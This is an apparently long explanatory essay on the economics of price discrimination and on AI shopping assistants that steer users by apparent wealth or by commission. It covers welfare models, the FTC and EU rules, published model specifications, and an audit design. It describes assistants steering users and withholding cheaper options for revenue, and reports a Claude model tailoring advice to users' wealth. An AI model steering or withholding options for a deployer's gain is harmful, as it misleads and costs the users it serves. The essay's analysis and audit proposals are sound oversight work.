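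But a deployer can make such checks harder. It can require users to log in, so that every conversation comes with a history, or block visitors that look automated. Hannak and colleagues had to space their searches a minute apart to avoid triggering the sites' security measures. An agent can also reveal information about its user, as the simulated shoppers in Alavi and Nozari's experiment did. Ana's agent would have to avoid mentioning her job or shopping like someone with her budget.

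People who most need this protection may be the least likely to use it. In the European Commission's survey, 60% of people either never used tools that hide their identity online, such as virtual private networks, or didn't know about them. People who struggled to make ends meet were also less aware of personalization. A comparison agent built into a phone or browser would reach many more of them, but the company that supplies it might earn commissions. Google, for example, makes the Chrome browser and is bringing shopping into Gemini. Such a company's agent would protect Ana only if its recommendations didn't depend on what the hotels paid.

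## Who gains and who loses

Segmenting buyers by ability to pay can let poorer people buy things they would otherwise go without, and it sometimes leaves buyers as a group better off. But economists have mostly shown these benefits for personalized pricing, where a seller can offer someone a lower price. An assistant that only steers buyers toward products, without setting prices, can cause many of the same losses with fewer of the gains.

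### Why the choice of groups matters

When a monopolist uses perfect personalized pricing, or first-degree discrimination, everyone who values the product above its cost buys it. Total surplus, the seller's profit plus consumer surplus, is therefore as large as possible, but buyers keep none of it. As Varian (1987) explains in *Price Discrimination*, the outcome is efficient because the seller maximizes its own gain while leaving the buyer no worse off, so no change could help one without hurting the other.

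Real sellers know less than this, so they have to group buyers. In *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2015) worked out every combination of profit and consumer surplus that grouping can produce. Suppose equal numbers of buyers value a product at €1, €2 and €3, and it costs nothing to make. A seller who must charge everyone the same price chooses €2. Two-thirds of buyers pay it, so profit averages €4/3 per buyer. Consumer surplus averages €1/3, all of it from the €3 buyers. The €1 buyers go without, although serving them would cost nothing.

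Now take six of these buyers, two at each value. Different groupings can double consumer surplus or eliminate it while leaving profit unchanged.

| Grouping | Buyers' values | Price | Profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One price for everyone | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 | €2 | €8 | €2 |
| Best for buyers | 1, 1, 2, 3 | €1 | €4 | €3 |
| | 2, 3 | €2 | €4 | €1 |
| Worst for buyers | 1, 1, 2, 3, 3 | €3 | €6 | €0 |
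| | 2 | €2 | €2 | €0 |
| Perfect personalized pricing | one group per value | €1, €2, €3 | €12 | €0 |

In the grouping that is best for buyers, the larger group has enough €1 buyers to make a low price worthwhile, since four sales at €1 earn as much as two at €2. Everyone buys, and average consumer surplus rises to €2/3. In the worst grouping, the larger group includes both €3 buyers, and selling only to them at €3 earns as much as selling to three people at €2. Average consumer surplus falls to zero, and half the buyers go without the product.

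In both cases two prices earn the seller the same amount in the larger group, and the table uses whichever one illustrates the point. *The Limits of Price Discrimination with a Bayesian Seller* (2026) observes that how a seller breaks such ties can determine whether buyers gain anything. Suppose there are 18 buyers, six at each value. One group contains all six €1 buyers, two €2 buyers and four €3 buyers, so each of the three prices earns €12. Another contains one €2 buyer and two €3 buyers, so €2 and €3 both earn €6. The other three €2 buyers form a group of their own. If the seller always picks the lowest of the tied prices, buyers gain €2/3 each on average, the maximum possible. If it always picks the highest, they gain nothing. But buyers' gains don't have to depend on how the seller breaks ties, because moving a few high-value buyers out of a low-price group makes the low price strictly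 more profitable there.

More generally, grouping can produce any combination of profit and consumer surplus in which profit is at least what the single price earns, consumer surplus isn't negative, and their sum doesn't exceed the maximum total. Kuwahara (2026), in *A Note on 'The Limits of Price Discrimination'*, found an error in a supporting proposition, but the main result stands.

The effect on buyers therefore depends on who chooses the groups. A seller with complete data would charge each buyer the most they would pay. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris suggest that an internet company with data on many consumers might instead choose the groups that are best for buyers, perhaps because of regulation or a longer-term business model. Suppose a retailer's own assistant chose the groups to maximize consumer surplus plus λ times the retailer's revenue. It would choose the groups that are best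 for buyers if λ were below 1, but if λ were above 1, it would separate buyers by exactly how much they would pay, leaving them no surplus.

Even the best grouping treats similar people differently. Of the two buyers willing to pay €3, one pays €1 and the other pays €2. Buyers who knew about the scheme would still have a reason to hide what they would pay, so that they looked as if they belonged in the cheaper group.

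### Group prices and total sales

Most sellers can't design groups this precisely and have to use ones they can recognise, such as students or business travellers. Pricing by such groups can raise total surplus only if it raises total sales. According to Kaftal, Richard Schmalensee showed this in 1981 and Hal Varian generalised it in 1985.

Suppose a hotel with plenty of empty rooms can sell 200 − p rooms to business travellers and 120 − p to other travellers at a price of p euros. It earns the most by charging €80 if everyone pays the same price, or €100 for business travellers and €60 for the others if it can price each group separately.

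| | One price | Group prices | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms sold | 160 | 160 | 0 |
| Hotel's profit | €12,800 | €13,600 | +€800 |
| Business travellers' surplus | €7,200 | €5,000 | −€2,200 |
| Other travellers' surplus | €800 | €1,800 | +€1,000 |
| Total surplus | €20,800 | €20,400 | −€400 |

The hotel sells the same number of rooms either way, but 20 of them go to other travellers instead of business travellers. The business travellers valued a room at €90 on average and the others value one at €70 on average, which accounts for the €400 loss. Aguirre, Cowan and Vickers (2009) call this the misallocation effect in *Monopoly Price Discrimination and Demand Curvature*. Total surplus rises only if the gain from extra sales outweighs this effect. That can happen if a lower price attracts many new buyers in one group while a higher price drives away few in the other.

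These calculations assume that the hotel serves both groups at the single price. If other travellers would buy only 60 − p rooms, the hotel would earn more by charging everyone €100, which would price them out. With group pricing, it could keep charging business travellers €100 and sell 30 more rooms to the others at €30, and nobody would pay more than under the single price. In the earlier example of four travellers, group pricing also let Dina, the student, book when she otherwise couldn't, but Ana and Carl paid more.

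A profit-maximizing seller also tends to offer the lower price to too few people. Varian calls this the Happy Hours Theorem, after the bars that sell cheap drinks early in the evening: "Happy Hours are always too short." If the seller has already chosen the most profitable cutoff for the lower price, extending it to slightly more people costs almost no profit, but those people clearly gain. A commercially tuned assistant that could offer discounts would therefore probably treat too few users as poor.

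### What competition changes

Competition can reverse the effect of personalized pricing. *On the Strategic Choice of Spatial Price Policy* (Thisse and Vives, 1988) models two firms competing for customers in different places. Suppose two hotels stand at opposite ends of a street. Travellers' destinations are spread evenly along it, and each traveller would pay €100 to avoid walking its full length. Rooms cost nothing to provide, and every traveller wants one. If each hotel must set a single price, both charge €100.

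If the hotels know where each traveller is going, they compete for every traveller separately. Someone whose destination is a quarter of the way along the street would pay €50 more for the nearer hotel. The farther hotel cuts its price to zero to win this customer, so the nearer one can charge only €50. The average price falls from €100 to €50, and the hotels lose half their profit. Thisse and Vives find that firms end up charging customers different prices even though the firms might all earn more with uniform ones.

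This result depends on where the travellers are going. Rhodes and Zhou (2024), in *Personalized Pricing and Competition*, point out that if most destinations are near the middle of the street, competition already keeps the hotels' single prices below €100. Personalized prices still help people near the middle, who have two good options, but people at the ends pay more than they did under single prices.

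In Rhodes and Zhou's more general model, personalized pricing helps buyers overall if nearly everyone would buy at uniform prices, and hurts them if many would buy nothing. This is partly because some buyers value only one of the products above its cost. That product's seller is effectively a monopolist for them and can take their whole surplus. More buyers are in this position when costs are high or few firms compete.

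Rhodes and Zhou show that consumers may lose more when only some firms have the data to personalize prices than when all or none do. This matters for assistants because a company such as Google may know far more about a shopper than a small rival does.

These models also assume that buyers see every offer. If an assistant names only one hotel, the rival's low price can't help Ana. Her choice then depends on the best alternative she knows about, and the assistant has a lot of influence over which alternatives she hears of.

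### Rich and poor buyers

The usual justification for charging richer people more, that it funds poorer people's access, holds only if the product wouldn't exist without the extra money. In the hotel example, other travellers pay €20 less under group pricing because the hotel can cut their price without cutting everyone's. The hotel keeps the business travellers' extra money. But if the hotel had fixed costs of €13,000, it would lose money at any single price but could stay open by charging €100 and €60.

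A serious objection is that prices also depend on people's alternatives. Under personalized pricing in Rhodes and Zhou's model, a buyer with two worthwhile options pays the seller's cost plus the difference in value between them. Suppose hotel rooms cost nothing to provide. Ana values one hotel at €200 and another at €190, so competition cuts her price to €10. Ben has less money and values the first hotel at €100. The second is far from his bus stop and worth only €30 to him, so he pays €70, seven times as much as Ana.

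Poorer people may often be in Ben's position, because they are less likely to have a car or a lender willing to offer them an ordinary loan. Staples' online prices and the earlier example of the high-fee loan both fit this pattern. Segmentation is therefore more likely to help poorer people when they buy something many sellers offer, such as a city hotel room, than when they need emergency credit.

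The verdict also depends on how much a euro counts for different people. Adding up consumer surplus treats a euro as equally valuable to everyone. Varian notes that surplus measures welfare exactly only if income doesn't affect what people would pay, which is hard to assume when the subject is ability to pay. A common alternative weights each euro by the inverse of the recipient's income, so a euro counts four times as much for someone earning €15,000 as for someone earning €60,000.

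Suppose those are the incomes of the other travellers and the business travellers. In business travellers' euros, the other travellers' €1,000 gain from group pricing counts as €4,000, which outweighs the €2,200 loss and leaves travellers €1,800 better off overall. Travellers gain overall whenever the business travellers' income is more than 2.2 times that of the others. The weighting also changes how the misallocation is judged, since a room worth €70 to a poorer traveller now counts for more than one worth €90 to a richer traveller.

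But the same weights make segmentation look much worse if the poorer group has fewer alternatives and pays the higher price. If the incomes were reversed, the loss of €2,200 would count as €8,800, and travellers as a group would have a weighted loss of €7,800. Income weights can therefore justify segmentation only if the seller happens to profit from charging poorer people less. Taxes and benefits can redistribute money using income records, whereas an assistant has to guess from a conversation and may charge a poor person the rich person's price.

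### Why steering is different

Steering can't lower the price of anything. Ben can already book the €95 hotel for €95, and an assistant that recommends it first saves him time but no money compared with a complete list. If the assistant doesn't mention that hotel to Ana, she loses an option and gets no discount on the others. Steering therefore lacks the main benefit of group pricing, a lower price for people who couldn't otherwise afford the product.

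Segmentation helped poorer users in the earlier example of the $100 and $250 rooms only because the alternative was to recommend the expensive room to everyone, which serves poorer users badly. A deployer could cite this benefit, but it disappears when segmentation is compared with showing everyone a complete and honest list.

Steering can raise or lower total surplus. In the example of the four travellers, steering Ana and Carl to the deluxe room earned the hotel an extra €180 and left each of them €20 worse off. Total surplus still rose by €140, because each valued the deluxe room €70 more than the standard one and it cost the hotel nothing extra to provide. If a deluxe room instead cost the hotel €80 more to provide, steering would still raise its profit by €20, but total surplus would fall by €20 because each upgrade would cost €10 more than it was worth to the traveller.

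The match can also be worse when the seller earns more on one product than on another. Ichihashi (2019), in *Online Privacy and Information Disclosure by Consumers*, notes that a seller who can produce one product more cheaply has a greater incentive to recommend it, even when the buyer would value another more. A higher commission has the same effect, as in the earlier example of Ana and the €310 hotel, and poorer travellers don't pay less as a result.

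### When buyers misjudge a product

All the gains so far depend on buyers knowing what a product is worth to them. If they misjudge it, as in *Steering Fallible Consumers*, a seller using perfect personalized pricing charges what they think it is worth. If a buyer would pay €3 for something worth €1 to them, the seller charges €3 and the buyer loses €2. Consumer surplus can then be negative, which is impossible in Bergemann, Brooks and Morris's model.

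The law professor Oren Bar-Gill argued in 2019 that algorithmic personalized pricing does more harm when it exploits people's misperceptions than when it responds to what they actually value, and that exploiting misperceptions can also reduce efficiency.

Higher sales are no longer a good sign either. Suppose a travel insurance policy costs €10 to provide and normally sells for €30. Some poorer travellers wouldn't pay that but would pay €15, because they wrongly believe the policy covers missed buses. Without that cover, it is worth €5 to them. A special price of €15 opens a new market and earns the insurer €5 per policy, just as in the case for wider access. But each buyer loses €10, so every extra sale reduces total surplus by €5.

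Sellers can also change a product to profit from customers' mistakes. Paul Heidhues and Botond Kőszegi showed in 2017 that a firm that knows a customer is naive is more willing to create inefficiency to exploit the customer's errors. For example, a lender might move more of a loan's cost into late fees for borrowers who wrongly expect to pay on time. An assistant can't redesign the loan, but it can recommend that lender without mentioning the late fees.

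People may also undervalue insurance they will need, and a discount or a persuasive recommendation could then help them. But rewarding an assistant only for sales does not favour these cases over cases where discounts or recommendations do harm.

### What users gain and lose by hiding information

If information about buyers can hurt them, one possible remedy is to let them decide what to reveal. *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing* (Ali, Lewis and Vasserman, 2023) shows that the benefit depends on what buyers can reveal and on how many sellers there are.

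Suppose a monopolist sells a product that costs nothing to make, and buyers value it at amounts spread evenly between €0 and €100. The most profitable single price is €50, which gives buyers an average surplus of €12.50. Letting each buyer either prove their exact value or reveal nothing, much like allowing or refusing tracking, never makes any buyer better off. The seller charges buyers who prove their value that full amount. The buyers who would pay the most stay silent, so the seller infers that silent buyers would pay more and charges them at least €50. In the worst case, the seller assumes that anyone silent would pay €100, and buyers gain nothing by keeping their value secret.

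Partial disclosure works better. If buyers with values below €50 can prove only that fact, such as with a student card, the seller offers them a price of €25. Everyone else still pays €50, and average surplus rises to about €15.60. With finer categories, average surplus can reach about €16.70, the seller's profit also rises, and nobody is worse off than under the single price.

This is the best theoretical support for discounts for poorer people, but it requires users to prove what they disclose. Ana can't show a student card she doesn't have, but she can tell an assistant that she is on a tight budget even if she isn't. If that claim earned a discount, everyone would have a reason to make it, and the assistant would soon have to ignore it. Voluntary disclosure also can't help with steering in the same way, because there is no discount to offer.

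When sellers compete, even all-or-nothing disclosure can help buyers, provided that they can tell different sellers different things. On the street with two hotels, a traveller going to the quarter of the street nearest one hotel would hide their destination from that hotel but reveal it to the other. The farther hotel would cut its price to zero to attract such travellers, and the nearer one would charge €50. Travellers going anywhere else would reveal their destination to both. Nobody would then pay more than €50, compared with €100 at uniform prices. But an assistant that deals with both hotels would know everything Ana had said, so she would have to trust it not to tell the nearer one.

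Consumers who withhold information also get worse advice. In Ichihashi's model, a consumer tells a seller something about their tastes, and the seller recommends one of several products. More information produces a better match, but it also lets the seller infer that the buyer will probably like the recommendation, so the seller raises the price.

Suppose a hotel has two rooms, and each is equally likely to be worth €110 or €200 to Ana, independently of the other. She can't judge them until the assistant recommends one. If she reveals nothing, the recommended room has an even chance of being worth €200 to her. The hotel earns more on average by charging €110 than €200, and Ana's average surplus is €45. If she reveals which room would suit her better, the chance rises to 75% and the hotel charges €200, so Ana gets a better room but no surplus.

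Ichihashi finds that a promise not to use personal information in pricing can make consumers worse off. If the hotel fixes its prices in advance, Ana no longer has a reason to hide her preferences. The hotel expects this and sets the fixed price at €200, because it knows its recommendations will usually be good. Sellers gain from the promise because it encourages people to reveal their preferences. Walmart could therefore benefit from its promise to "price the product, not the person" even if it keeps that promise.

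The fixed price needn't be high, since competition or regulation could limit it. If Ana could count on paying €110 whatever she said, she could describe her preferences freely and would have an average surplus of €67.50. Staying silent leaves her €22.50 worse off than that, but still better off than speaking openly to a hotel that will use what she says to set the price.

One person's caution also can't do much about prices that depend on what everyone reveals. Ichihashi compares this to a tragedy of the commons. When prices are the same for everyone, each shopper gains by revealing more and getting better recommendations, but if most do, the seller raises the price for all of them. Ichihashi (2023), in *Dynamic Privacy Choices*, finds that a platform can lead users into a similar position by gradually weakening its privacy protection, until they have little privacy and low benefits but still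 use it heavily.

Hiding information from an assistant is especially harmful to users when it needs the details that reveal what they can afford in order to answer their request. If someone conceals money problems to avoid a high-fee loan, the assistant may recommend an ordinary loan that they have no chance of getting.

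## What the assistant's objective should say

Users who hide information from an assistant get worse advice, so protecting them depends largely on what the law requires of deployers and what developers train assistants to pursue. Most of the law on personalized pricing concerns the price itself, so it doesn't cover an assistant that shows Ana only the €310 hotel when everyone pays the same price for it.

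### What the law covers

On 19 August 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement about personalized pricing. A law firm's summary, WilmerHale's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (2026), says the FTC uses the term to mean setting a price by analyzing a consumer's personal data to infer things such as what that person is willing to pay. Baker McKenzie's *FTC proposes enforcement framework for personalized pricing* (2026) adds that the inferences can include how likely someone is to shop around, which Staples roughly captured with distance to a rival.

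A business that personalizes prices would have to clearly disclose that it does so, the basis for the price, and the type of data used. Without that disclosure, the FTC would probably consider the practice unfair or deceptive under Section 5 of the FTC Act, because shoppers reasonably expect to see the same price as anyone else at the same place and time.

The FTC (2026) later extended the comment deadline to 25 September, and the statement was still a proposal when comments closed. PPC Land's *Retailers face FTC enforcement over undisclosed personalized pricing* points out that even a final version wouldn't ban anything. InfoLawGroup's *The Price Is Right, Just Not the Same for Everyone* (2026) quotes the FTC's concession that Congress hasn't given it authority to prohibit personalized pricing "in all circumstances".

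If the €310 hotel costs €310 for everyone, there is no personalized price to disclose. But the FTC's reasoning might still apply, because Section 5 covers deceptive practices of every kind, and someone who asks an assistant for a good hotel presumably expects the answer not to depend on which hotel pays the most commission. The FTC has already used Section 5 against paid recommendations. In 2020, LendEDU, a site that compared student loans and other financial products, agreed to pay $350,000 to settle charges that it had sold places in rankings it called objective. A deployer that described its advice as independent while training the assistant on commissions would run a similar risk, though the FTC would find it harder to pursue a deployer that made no such promise.

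Disclosure also works less well in a conversation. In an FTC example, a retailer tells customers that it estimated their willingness to pay from earlier purchases through the same account. A customer who knows this can correct a mistake or shop without logging in. Alavi and Nozari argue that rules about particular data fields can't cover what shoppers reveal by the way they shop, because no field records it. A hotel assistant could accurately disclose that it uses whatever Ana writes, but she still wouldn't know which remark had cost her money.

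New York's disclosure law, in force since November 2025, requires a business that sets a price with an algorithm and personal data to display the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data" near the price. WilmerHale reports that New Jersey has also passed a law to curb personalized pricing. The firm counts special offers as personalized pricing, so its definition would cover a hotel that sends Ben and Dina half-price vouchers. But even a ban on all personalized prices, including discounts, would not cover steering.

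European law comes closer to covering it. Since May 2022, the Consumer Rights Directive has required online sellers to tell buyers when automated decision-making has personalized a price. The same reform added rules on ranking to the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. A service that lets consumers search among products from different traders must explain the main parameters behind its ranking and can't conceal that a trader paid for a higher place. The directive defines ranking as the relative prominence of products, whatever the technology, which seems broad enough to include a chat reply that names one hotel first.

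According to the reform's explanatory text, payment can include an increased commission that specifically leads to a higher ranking. An assistant that favours the hotels with the highest commission rates would therefore probably need to disclose this. But if every hotel pays the same 15% commission, no hotel has paid for a higher ranking, even though the deployer earns more from the expensive ones. The duty to explain rankings doesn't apply to a retailer's assistant that sells only the retailer's own products.

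The EU's AI Act goes beyond requiring disclosure. Since February 2025, it has prohibited AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation", if they materially distort behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The prohibition covers effects as well as intentions, so a deployer couldn't defend itself by showing that nobody designed the behaviour. An assistant that steers people in financial trouble to high-fee loans might well break this rule. Steering Ana to an overpriced room almost certainly wouldn't, because being well off isn't a vulnerability and overpaying for a room is hardly significant harm.

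| Rule | Personalized prices | Steering at uniform prices |
|---|---|---|
| FTC's proposed statement | Disclosure | Not covered |
| New York's law | Disclosure in fixed words | Not covered |
| EU Consumer Rights Directive | Disclosure | Not covered |
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Banned if misleading | Disclosure of ranking criteria and paid placement |
| EU AI Act | Banned if it exploits a vulnerability and causes significant harm | Same |

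A deployer could therefore legally steer well-off users in most cases, sometimes with a disclosure. "Sponsored" labels barely changed what people chose in the e-book experiment, so better protection has to come from the assistant's objective.

### Candidate rules for the objective

The earlier example of the $100 and $250 rooms is a useful test. Recommending the expensive room to a well-off user leaves that user $4 worse off on average and earns the deployer an extra $6.50. Recommending it to a poorer user loses the deployer $3.50.

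The simplest rule sets λ to 0, which gives revenue no weight. The assistant then recommends the cheap room to everyone, and the deployer earns $6.00 per conversation, 35% less than the $9.25 it could earn by segmenting. Training no longer rewards steering for the revenue it brings, but it may leave habits from pretraining in place.

How the developer measures benefit also matters a good deal. If the measure is completed bookings, or ratings given right after the chat, the objective can end up rewarding revenue again, because talking a user into the $250 room counts as a success.

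A deployer that needs income can instead earn it from labelled advertisements beside the answer, as OpenAI does. The recommendation then earns nothing directly, but it can still affect income, because an incomplete answer can make the advertisement next to it more attractive. Suppose an advertisement earns $1.50 per click, and users click 2% of the time after a complete list of hotels and 3% of the time after a list without the cheapest one. The incomplete list then earns $45 per thousand conversations, compared with $30 for the complete one. Training that ignores advertising income doesn't reward a chat model for this extra revenue, but the people who decide which model to release still have a reason to prefer one that gives incomplete lists. To separate recommendations from advertising income, the deployer would also have to keep advertising figures out of that decision. The advertising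 system itself could still segment users.

A third possibility is to allow revenue some weight but cap it. This gives users a precise guarantee. If the assistant recommends a rather than some other option b, then a must score at least as high:

U(a) + λR(a) ≥ U(b) + λR(b)

Rearranging gives

U(b) − U(a) ≤ λ[R(a) − R(b)]

The user's expected loss is therefore at most λ times the extra revenue. With λ capped at 0.1, the assistant would recommend the $250 room to a well-off user only if that user's expected loss were 65 cents or less. The expected loss is $4, so the assistant recommends the cheaper room.

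The cap on λ has to be set for the most harmful product the assistant might recommend. A cap of 0.6 would prevent steering a well-off user to the expensive room, which starts at a λ of about 0.62, but would still allow steering a poorer user to the high-fee loan in the earlier example, which starts at 0.5. If the training score reflects only a fifth of what users lose, a nominal λ of 0.1 works like 0.5. Even a loss limited to $2 is harder on Ben than on Ana. A low cap might be a reasonable compromise for a shop's own assistant, which few people expect to be neutral, but it is a poor standard for an assistant presented as being on the user's side.

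Banning all use of wealth cues can backfire if the assistant's objective still counts revenue. Suppose λ, the weight on revenue, is 3 and the expensive room is worth $4 less to users in either group. An assistant with perfect cues would recommend the cheap room to poorer users. Without cues, it has to treat everyone as average. The expensive room then raises expected revenue by $1.50, which counts as $4.50 and outweighs the $4 loss, so the assistant recommends the expensive room to poorer users too.

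The ban also blocks tailoring that helps the user. Ben would no longer read about the €95 hotel first, and someone with no chance of getting an ordinary loan might be told to apply for one. The ban would also be difficult to enforce, since proxies for income remain after a developer deletes income data. A milder version would let the assistant use a budget the user has stated but not one it has inferred. That would respect what people ask for, though it wouldn't help those who are short of money and don't mention it.

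The last candidate lets wealth affect advice only through the user's benefit. In symbols, the assistant maximizes

E(U | a, s) + λE(R | a)

The cues, s, appear in the first term but not the second, so the assistant can use them to work out what would suit Ana but not to predict what she can be sold. The assistant would start steering well-off users to the expensive room at a λ of about 2.67 instead of 0.62, and poorer users to the high-fee loan at about 1.47 instead of 0.5.

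The rule still lets the assistant segment users for revenue to some extent, because revenue affects recommendations most for users who lose the least. In the earlier commission example, it would allow a λ of 1 to move Ana but not Ben to the €310 hotel. Setting λ to 0 would prevent this while still letting the assistant consider what people can afford.

A good objective for an adviser would therefore combine the first rule with the last. It would tell the assistant to recommend what serves the user best, consider the user's means where they change what is best, and ignore what anyone earns from the choice. It should also tell the assistant to mention the cheapest option that meets the request. This gives Ana one more sentence to read, but it protects her if the assistant has misjudged her means or learned in pretraining to favor luxury options.

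The assistant also shouldn't withhold expensive options from people who seem poor. Ben may have saved up for an anniversary, and an assistant that never mentioned the €310 hotel would have ruled it out for him.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised

OpenAI has published something close to this objective, at least for its own revenue. Its *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how it wants its models to behave, has a section called "No other objectives" that prohibits them from pursuing "revenue or upsell for OpenAI or other large language model providers". The section has the highest level of authority, so neither users nor the businesses that build on the models can override it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the section as a commitment to optimize replies for user benefit and not for revenue.

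In an example from the section, a user on ChatGPT's free plan is curious about upgrading but gives a wealth cue by mentioning that money is tight. OpenAI approves of a reply in which the model compares the plans and suggests that the free one may be enough, and rejects one in which the model urges the user to upgrade. OpenAI still allows a model to recommend a paid plan when that clearly fits the user's goals and circumstances. A ban on using any wealth cues would forbid this kind of user-serving tailoring.

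The prohibition doesn't mention the revenue of other businesses. A hotel site that builds an assistant on OpenAI's model is a "developer" in OpenAI's terms, and models should follow a developer's instructions unless they conflict with a higher rule. The document's other examples include a sales assistant for cars. This section could therefore allow an instruction to show premium rooms first when a guest seems affluent, although OpenAI separately prohibits using its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation.

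OpenAI gives developers this freedom partly because it expects those who restrict their users too much to lose them to competitors. That may be true of restrictions users notice, such as a refusal to discuss something. It is less convincing for steering, because Ana won't switch assistants over a hotel she never heard about.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with the order of authority fundamentally unchanged. The prohibition on revenue goals has therefore probably survived, though OpenAI did move another top-level section, on side effects such as spending the user's money, down to a level that users can override.

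The new version also adds a subsection on how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people want (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). In Mowshowitz's summary, the model should adjust to a user's history without overgeneralizing from it or overriding the details of a request, and should work the information in silently or naturally when possible. The warning about overgeneralizing would help Ana when she books a family holiday after a business trip. But if the assistant adjusted silently, she couldn't correct a wrong guess about her budget, because she wouldn't know it had made one.

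These documents describe intended behaviour. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new version (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). The reasons it gave for such gaps in March 2026 include that training can accidentally teach behaviour that contradicts the document, and that a model can give the right replies in training for the wrong reasons. OpenAI has released test scenarios to measure how well its models comply, but a few representative scenarios are unlikely to reveal segmentation unless they include matched users who differ only in apparent wealth. The Model Spec also covers the model and not the whole product, so it doesn't settle what the advertising system may do.

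The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 deals with deployers more directly. Businesses that build on Claude can limit or adjust what it does for users, but they can't use it to work against those users. Claude is also supposed to give Anthropic's interests no special weight in its advice. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character with OpenAI's emphasis on rules, and the difference matters for steering. Hiding the €95 hotel from Ana after she asks for the cheapest one would clearly work against her. Showing her a €310 room first because it earns the business more is a closer call, since she would probably enjoy it, and Claude has to use its judgement.

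In the flight experiments, Claude 4.5 Opus never favored sponsors when it reasoned before answering, but the later Opus 4.8 still tailored its advice to users' wealth.

### How selection can undo clean training

An assistant trained without regard to revenue can still steer people if the deployer chooses between versions by revenue. Suppose a developer trains eight versions purely for helpfulness, and all eight score the same. On average, they recommend the $250 room to 30% of well-off users, but the rate varies by chance between versions, with a standard deviation of five percentage points. Each extra point earns the deployer about three cents per conversation.

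If the versions differ in no other way that affects revenue, and the live test is accurate, the winner will recommend the expensive room to about 37% of well-off users on average. That is a small change, but if the developer builds the next eight versions from each winner and the deployer repeats the test, the figure would reach about 66% after five rounds. Real tests are noisier and versions differ in many other ways, so the drift would be slower, but in the same direction.

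Using revenue only to rule out bad versions doesn't fully solve the problem. If the deployer discarded the four versions that earned the least and picked one of the rest at random, the figure would still rise by almost four points per round.

Selecting versions by revenue amounts to a positive λ that appears nowhere in the training objective. The safest remedy is to choose versions by the same measure of user benefit used in training, and to look at revenue only afterward. A deployer that can't afford the chosen version could raise its subscription price or change its fees, which affects revenue without rewarding worse advice. A deployer that still chooses by revenue should at least test whether the chosen version treats rich and poor users more differently than the previous one did. To protect users fully, OpenAI's commitment to optimize replies for user benefit would need to cover the choice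 of version as well as training.

### An audit that crosses wealth with commission

An audit can separate tailoring for the user from tailoring for the deployer by varying two things at once. The auditor writes matched requests from invented users, or personas, who seem either rich or poor. The hotels and their prices stay the same. In half of the conversations, one hotel pays the deployer a commission, and in the other half it doesn't. The auditor then counts how often the assistant recommends that hotel. The results might look like this:

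| | Rich personas | Poor personas | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| With commission | 70% | 35% | 35 points |
| Without commission | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
| Effect of commission | 30 points | 25 points | 5 points |

A gap of 30 points remains when nobody earns anything, so only five of the 35 points are revenue-serving. An auditor who saw only the first row would attribute far too much of the gap to the commission. The commission also makes the assistant recommend the hotel much more often to everyone, which is a more serious problem in this example than the extra segmentation. An audit should report both the five-point increase in the gap and the overall increase in recommendations.

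Small differences between gaps take many conversations to measure. About 30 would be enough for the 35-point gap to reach twice its standard error, but the five-point difference would need about 4,900. The commission increases segmentation when measured in percentage points but reduces it when measured in odds. Rich personas have 4.3 times the odds of poor ones of getting the recommendation with the commission, and 6 times the odds without it. Percentage points are better for measuring harm because they correspond to the number of people who get a different recommendation. An auditor should choose a scale before seeing the results.

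The 30-point gap may not serve users, even though nobody was paid. It could come from a stereotype, such as the idea that executives always want luxury. To check, the auditor could have all the personas ask for the cheapest suitable room, as Priyanshu and colleagues did with flights. Any remaining gap would be hard to defend as good advice.

The audit has a more serious limit when an assistant has already learned from revenue. Suppose training on commissions taught an assistant to recommend expensive hotels to executives, and it never sees the commission on a particular booking. Removing the commission during the audit would change nothing, so the gap would be 35 points in both rows and the auditor would attribute none of it to revenue. The auditor would need to run the same requests on the model from before that training. If the earlier model had a gap of 12 points, the training would account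 for the other 23.

Outsiders can't run this audit alone, because they can't switch off a real commission or obtain the earlier model. A regulator could require deployers to keep a copy of the model from before any training or selection on revenue, and to let auditors test it. That would be a modest burden for a company that trains its own model. A small retailer that only writes instructions for someone else's model could run the audit with and without the instructions about revenue.

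### What users can do themselves

Users can already protect themselves somewhat by changing what they ask. In one experiment, asking for every option in a neutral table almost eliminated sponsored recommendations, and in several models, stating a maximum price removed most of the gap between richer and poorer users. Both requests affect only how the assistant handles the options it has. Stating a maximum price also reveals what the user is willing to pay, so someone who would pay €200 but hopes to pay €100 is better off naming the lower figure first.

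People who let an agent shop for them have less room for this kind of caution. In one of OpenAI's examples of good behaviour, an assistant that is about to book a business trip asks the user to confirm a total budget of $4,000, which protects the user from unwelcome surprises. But if the company behind the assistant earned commissions, the user would also have told the company how much it could get them to spend.

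Alavi and Nozari consider the case where the buyer's agent and the seller's assistant are separate. They argue that telling the agent to be discreet can't solve the problem, because the agent reveals what its user would pay by shopping the way that user would. Their evidence is that a model could still estimate willingness to pay after they had deleted personal details from the finished transcripts. But they never told the described shoppers to protect privacy. An agent told to hide its user's means might shop quite differently from one whose words a model edited afterwards, so this simple defence is worth testing.

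They propose three designs instead, none of which they tested. In the first, an intermediary turns the user's description into a generic query before it reaches the seller. A consultant who flies every week would be described only as a buyer who wants comfortable headphones with strong noise cancellation. Results from the simulated buyers who had only a secret budget suggest that this could work, since those buyers asked general questions and revealed little about what they could spend. The user loses some personal advice, and the intermediary has to know which details matter. It is useful for the seller to know that the buyer wants noise cancellation, for example, but this also hints at frequent flights. The agent could still reveal what its user can afford later, by the way it reacts to prices.

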